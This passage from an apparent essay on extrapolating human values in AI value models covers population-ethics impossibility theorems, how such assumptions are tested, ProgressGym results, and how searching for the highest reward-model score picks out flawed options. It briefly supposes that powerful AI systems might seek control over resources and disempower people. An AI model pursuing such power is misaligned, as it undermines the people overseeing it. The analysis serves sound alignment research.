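He recommends building uncertainty into the objective. A system could use a ranking that leaves some pairs of options unranked, or assign probabilities to different complete rankings. Each complete ranking violates at least one of the four conditions, so the probabilities of violating each condition add up to at least 100%, and at least one of them is 25% or more. In general, for a cycle of *n* comparisons, the highest probability is at least 1/*n*.

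One response is that developers could choose which condition to violate, as Huemer in effect does. Eckersley thinks this would be irresponsible while people disagree so much about which one to give up. Another response is that present systems make only small changes to the world. Eckersley replies that small decisions already involve the same conflicts, and that a chain of them can add up to a bad result.

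The system still has to act, which is a more serious difficulty. If it maximises the probability-weighted average of the values from several rankings, that average is also a fixed objective and violates one of the conditions. Eckersley suggests other rules, such as acting only when one option is clearly more likely to be best and otherwise asking a person. He admits that none of the ways to handle open comparisons is ideal. He also conjectures that powerful systems with uncertain objectives would be less likely to disempower people, but he doesn't prove it. Control over resources could be useful to a system whichever of its candidate objectives was correct.

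How much this matters depends on which choices arise. *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics* considers the possibility that, given the facts about climate change, every theory of population ethics recommends the same policy. The theorems would then make no practical difference to that decision. Similarly, a system using Broome's theory could choose Z over B without knowing the neutral level, but would have to ask someone before choosing between A and Z.

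## How the assumptions can be tested and where testing stops

Nobody can observe people choosing between populations of billions, but most structural assumptions also predict something about options that people have judged or could soon judge. For each assumption, the table lists these predictions, how researchers have tested it, and which questions their tests have not answered.

| Assumption | Novelty it reaches | Prediction on the support | Tests | Still untested |
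|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance | New pairings of a spurious feature with other features | The same relation in every environment at hand | Coloured digits; trolley dilemmas in 42 countries | Environments without data |
| Causal features | New wordings, and new pairings of known features | A judgment changes only if a causal feature does | UltraFeedback with the correlation reversed; CausalRM, CARD and ReCouPLe | Features that no judged option has |
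| A causal model of judging | Unfamiliar cases that matter through familiar ends | Judgments follow the model's inputs | The fishing hook; the queues | Very high stakes; acts with no obvious description |
| Additivity | New combinations of familiar parts | The value of every judged combination | Birnbaum's pairs of acts; the Moral Machine; Moral Composition Arena | Combinations nobody has judged |
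| Fixed weights on attributes | New products with known attributes | How many people choose each existing option | BART; benefit transfer | The constant for the new product |
| Slopes no more extreme than those observed | Larger amounts of a familiar feature | Nothing | Trees and shellfish, with part of the range hidden | Slopes beyond the data |
| Axioms of population ethics | Populations of any size | Rankings of small populations | Arrhenius's theorems; the surveys by Caviola and colleagues | Which axiom to give up |

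### Predictions on the support

Additivity is easy to refute. Suppose that, under additivity, people's ratings of three lives imply that a long solitary life is worth 50 points. If people rate that life at 35, the values of length and company are not additive. The rating scale could explain the mismatch, but a test such as double cancellation rules out that explanation because it uses only rankings.

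Invariance is only partly open to testing. Arjovsky proves in his thesis that, under some conditions, a predictor's average error in any environment is at most

δ_err + *C* · δ_inv.

Here δ_err is a limit on its error in training, *C* is the largest possible error on a single case, and δ_inv is the largest difference between any two environments in how people label cases with the same features. If these are 0.05, 1 and 0.02, the error is at most 0.07 everywhere. A developer can estimate the training error and compare the environments she has data for, such as the ten pairs among five countries. But δ_inv covers every possible environment, including those without data, and Arjovsky calls invariance across all of them "a priori unverifiable". To infer invariance from the training environments, she has to assume that a common relation exists and that those environments are varied enough to reveal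 it.

No test on the support can contradict an assumed bound on slopes outside it, whatever people value. The bound's limits are the steepest and flattest slopes on the support, so no slope there can exceed them. Pfister and Bühlmann show that the resulting upper and lower limits on the function's value both equal the function itself on the support.

A developer can run a mock test by hiding part of the range. She might set aside all judgments of lives longer than 60 years, take the slopes from shorter lives, and predict the judgments she hid. If every year up to 100 adds one point, her predictions will be perfect under both Count and Cap, which differ only after 100 years. The test shows that slopes between 60 and 100 years are like those below 60, but not whether they stay the same after 100.

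People can test a causal claim only if they can change the supposed cause. Jakobsen (2021), in *Causality and Generalizability*, explains that causal conclusions from observation alone always rest on causal assumptions that cannot be falsified. He gives the example of the equation *Y* = γ*X* + ε. As a statistical model, it describes only how *X* and *Y* occur together, though it can be misread as saying that raising *X* would raise *Y*. If *X* is the length of a reply and *Y* is its approval rating, thoroughness could be increasing both, while length has no effect on approval. Lengthening replies without making them more thorough would show whether length itself raises approval, at least for ordinary lengths. Nobody can yet test the effects of longer human lives this way.

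### What a passed test leaves open

Suppose a developer considers three accounts of human values equally likely. In the first, the value of an option is always the sum of the values of its parts. In the second, the parts always interact. In the third, the values add up among options like those people have already judged, but the parts interact elsewhere. She tests whether values add up among options like those already judged, and the test passes. If it would have failed under the second account, the result rules that account out and raises the probability of the first from one third to one half.

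A thousand further tests on the support would leave it at one half. For any two accounts A and B, the rule for updating on a result is

odds of A against B afterwards = odds before × P(result | A) / P(result | B).

If A and B predict the result equally well, the last fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same. So early tests can be very informative by eliminating accounts that fail on the support, but they can't distinguish an assumption from a rival that agrees with it there. The final figure of one half comes from the probabilities the developer started with.

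Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, discuss the same difficulty with missing data. They report that recent election polls in the United States commonly have response rates below 2%. Suppose that 2% of the people called respond, and 52% of those favour a certain candidate. What the pollster can conclude about everyone she called depends on what she assumes about the rest:

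| Assumption about people who did not respond | Candidate's support among everyone called |
|---|---|
| None | 1% to 99% |
| Within 5 points of those who did respond | 47% to 57% |
| The same as those who did respond | 52% |

Calling more people at the same response rate would not narrow the first range. Unjudged options are like the people who did not respond, so collecting more judgments of the usual kind would not reduce the uncertainty about them. Dominitz and Manski conclude that only a different type of data or a further assumption can help. They see no sign that AI systems based on current machine learning will handle such problems better than people do.

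The table also illustrates Manski's Law of Decreasing Credibility, which is that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger. Arjovsky describes a similar tension in machine learning, where assumptions that are too strong don't hold even approximately, and those that are too weak don't improve predictions.

Manski's law is easiest to defend when one assumption implies another. If non-respondents are the same as respondents, they are also within five points of them, so the stronger assumption can't be more probable than the weaker one. But neither additivity nor a bound on slopes implies the other, so we have to judge which is more credible from the evidence for each, not from the law.

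*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) uses the term "incredible certitude" for exact predictions that rest on unsupported assumptions. One source of it is "wishful extrapolation", in which researchers use untenable assumptions to extrapolate. Manski blames incentives, since other scientists reward strong findings and the public wants simple answers. With reward models, the output format itself encourages incredible certitude, because a single score looks as definite for a reply unlike any in the training data as for one that resembles thousands of them.

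A refuted assumption can still be useful in a weaker form. *Salvaging Falsified Instrumental Variable Models* (2018) relaxes an assumption by an amount *c*. In one example, the data contradict the assumption until *c* reaches 0.1, and larger values of *c* allow a wider range of conclusions. We could treat additivity the same way. If addition predicts 50 points for the long solitary life but people value it at 35, we can allow interactions of up to 15 points. Another combination for which addition predicts 60 could then be worth between 45 and 75. But 15 points is only the smallest allowance that fits the judgments so far, and the parts of a combination that nobody has judged could interact more strongly.

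### Harder tests

Developers often test a model on a random tenth of their data. Those cases resemble the other nine tenths, so they reveal little about extrapolation. A harder test is to exclude a whole domain from training, such as all questions about medicine, or all data from a particular period, and have the model predict the excluded cases.

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) held out periods of history. They grouped texts written between 1221 and 2022, almost all in English, by century, then trained two sizes of Llama 3 further on each century's texts. This gave them 18 models to stand in for people of the past, and they used a questionnaire to summarise each model's values as 19 numbers.

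In the test most relevant here, an AI system goes through the centuries in order and learns from the preferences of each stand-in. It scores higher the closer its values are to those of the stand-ins, with more weight on later centuries. Some versions of the system adopted the latest preferences. Others extended the trend, either one century ahead with a straight line or two centuries ahead with a curve. The table gives the better result from two variants of each method.

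| Training method | Latest preferences | Straight line | Curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a reward model | 23.3 | 27.2 | 29.5 |
| Directly on comparisons, without a reward model | 31.7 | 31.3 | 30.1 |

Linear extrapolation was never the best method, and the highest score came from a method that made no forecast. So on this test, the most obvious way to extrapolate moral change had no reliable advantage over following the change without forecasting it.

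Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory and acknowledge that their stand-ins seem limited in how well they reflect historical trends in values. Llama 3's original training also included a great deal of modern text, so a thirteenth-century stand-in may have some modern values. Nine centuries provide only eight transitions between centuries. Because the test scores predictions by their closeness to later values, a correct prediction of moral decline would score as well as a correct prediction of moral improvement.

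Developers can also make a test harder by deliberately breaking correlations. They can ask people about long solitary lives, or about truthful replies that ignore the instructions, because rival explanations of the existing judgments predict different judgments in these cases. Such cases matter because tests on similar pairs barely revealed the problem in the UltraFeedback experiment. But there are many correlations to break, since even 20 features form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. And once people have judged long solitary lives, the support has grown only a little to include them, and the assumption is still untested beyond the new edge.

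Researchers can also register a prediction by publishing it before they collect the data, as Agrawal and colleagues did for the Moral Machine. McFadden's forecast for BART shows why this is useful, since the published figure seems to date from after the results were known. A useful registration would include a rival model's predictions, because a result that both models predicted can't favour either.

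The researchers should also specify in advance which judgment about a new option will count. People who reflected on large populations gave different answers from people who answered quickly, and shoppers valued dinnerware differently when they saw two sets side by side than when they saw each set alone. Without a fixed procedure, researchers could dismiss any unwelcome answer as hasty and ask people to deliberate again until they gave the predicted one.

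Suppose a new treatment lets people live to 120, and after a month of deliberation a group judges the 20 extra years worth about 20 points. Count predicted this and Cap predicted zero, so the judgment is strong evidence against Cap. But a function that gives one point per year up to 150 and nothing after that would also have predicted 20.

Assumptions can also be tested for logical consistency, which requires no new judgments and so works beyond the support. Arrhenius proved that some attractive conditions on rankings of populations can't all hold, without collecting anyone's judgments about two trillion people. A developer could similarly check whether the assumptions behind a value model contradict each other when applied to extreme options. A contradiction would mean that at least one of them is false, but the developer wouldn't know which from the contradiction alone.

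### The comparison with science

One might reply that all science extrapolates in this way. Physicists, for example, have observed a tiny part of the universe and apply their laws to the rest. Manski quotes the philosopher Kyle Stanford, who reports that most thinkers see no reason to believe only "the least we can get away with" instead of everything the evidence entitles us to believe.

When several hypotheses fit the data, scientists often choose the simplest. That would favour Count over Cap, since Cap needs an extra clause about what happens after 100 years. Manski objects that he knows of no serious reason to think simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. He also asks why scientists should choose one hypothesis at all, when they could report what each plausible one predicts. The economist Milton Friedman recommended choosing one and admitted that the choice must be somewhat arbitrary.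 In Manski's view, Friedman never explained why scientists needed to choose.

Tom Sterkenburg, a philosopher of science, argues from statistical learning theory that preferring simple hypotheses is a good means of learning from data. His argument doesn't assume that the truth is simple. But the theory's standard guarantees apply only to new cases from the same source as the data, so they don't cover a life of 1,000 years.

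The success of science is a better argument for trusting extrapolation than simplicity is. Extrapolations in physics have often succeeded, which seems a good reason to trust the next one. Critics can reply that past successes support the next extrapolation only if the new case resembles the earlier ones, and the record can't show that it does. Hume made this point about all reasoning from experience. Taken to its limit, it would also undermine our confidence that the sun will rise tomorrow, so it can't be a special objection to extrapolating values.

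More importantly, the law of gravitation has worked for falling stones, tides and planets, which differ enormously in scale. The record for values consists of a few cases, such as BART and the experiments with lotteries, in which most of the features were familiar. Failures are also harder to recognise for values. Anyone can see when a prediction about an eclipse is wrong, but if people reject an option that a model predicted they would like, the model may be wrong, or they may have misunderstood the option or not thought about it for long enough.

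### Rare failures and the highest score

Even a long record of success can mislead if a system uses the model to search for the best option. Suppose an assumption passes tests on 3,000 randomly chosen options. We can then be 95% confident that it fails for no more than about 1 option in 1,000, since a higher failure rate would probably have produced at least one failure in the sample. But this bound applies only to options chosen at random from the same source, so it doesn't cover options that a system picks by searching for the highest score.

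Consider a million options whose true values follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The value model scores 999 in every 1,000 of them exactly right. For the remaining 1,000 options the assumption fails, and this adds a random error with a standard deviation of 10 to the true value. These are typical results:

| Option | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score overall | 33 | 0.3 |
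| Best of the correctly scored options | 4.9 | 4.9 |

The scores of the 1,000 flawed options have a standard deviation of √(1² + 10²), or about 10.05. The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is usually about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, which here is 33 points. On average, only 1/101 of a flawed option's score comes from its true value, so an option that scores 33 is worth about 0.3, hardly more than one picked at random.

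About 310 of the flawed options score higher than the best correctly scored one. Yet the model would rank 99.9% of random pairs of the million options correctly, so a developer who tested it on random pairs would have good reason to think it was accurate.

The danger depends on how many options the system can consider and how large the errors are. With 100 options, there is a 90% chance that none is flawed, in which case the system picks the best one. If the errors had a standard deviation of 1 instead of 10, the highest flawed score would typically be about 4.6, and the system would choose a correctly scored option more often than not. The example assumes that the errors are unrelated to the true values. If the errors only made options look worse than they are, the system might miss some good options, but it would not mistake a mediocre one for the best.

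### Ranges, abstaining and asking people

A system could work with ranges instead of single scores. Dominitz and Manski recommend first eliminating every option that is dominated, meaning that some other option is at least as good in every possible case and better in at least one. In the earlier example with ranges, the five lives are together worth 400 points, so they dominate the life of 300 years, which is worth at most 300. The life of 1,000 years is worth between 100 and 1,000 points, so it could be worth more or less than the five lives, and neither option dominates the other.

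Dominitz and Manski stress that no rule is uniquely best for choosing among the remaining options. One common rule is to choose the option with the best worst case. Here that favours the five lives, which are worth 400, because the long life could be worth as little as 100. Another is to minimise the largest possible regret, meaning how much better the rejected option could turn out to be. This rule favours the long life, because choosing it could lose at most 300 points, if it is worth 100, while choosing the five lives could lose 600, if the long life is worth 1,000. The ranges show that the data don't settle the question, but someone still has to decide how cautious to be.

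Ranges would protect a system from the flawed options only if they were wide for those options. If every range depended on the assumption that fails, a flawed option could have a narrow range around a score of 33. The ranges therefore have to be based on weaker assumptions than the scores are, though even Pfister and Bühlmann's ranges depend on the assumption about slopes.

A system could also abstain when an option looks too good to be true. Suppose it ignored all of the million options that scored above 4 and picked at random from those scoring between 3.5 and 4. It would choose a correctly scored option about 92% of the time, and its choice would be worth about 3.4 on average. That is less than the 4.9 of the best correctly scored option, but far more than 0.3. This depends on where the cut-off is, though. If it were 5, flawed options would still outnumber correctly scored ones among those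 scoring between 4.5 and 5. Choosing a good cut-off requires another assumption about options that nobody has judged, namely how often they really are that valuable.

Abstaining also has drawbacks. A hospital that declines an unfamiliar treatment leaves its patients with the old one, which may be worse.

Finally, the system could ask people to go through the million options from the highest score down. They would have to reject about 310 flawed ones before reaching the best correctly scored option, which is manageable. But this works only if they can recognise a flawed option from its description. When an option describes a society unlike any that has existed, they may extrapolate from the same familiar cases as the model and make the same mistake.

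People can judge an option better if some of them have tried it, so one could extend lives in small steps, from 100 years to 120 and then 150. Each new option would then be only slightly outside the support. But people's values may change along the way, as commuters' choices may have changed once they knew BART. People who had reached 900 might be glad to continue to 1,000, while people today, if asked about the whole sequence in advance, might refuse to start. The judgments of these two groups would not show which of them should decide.
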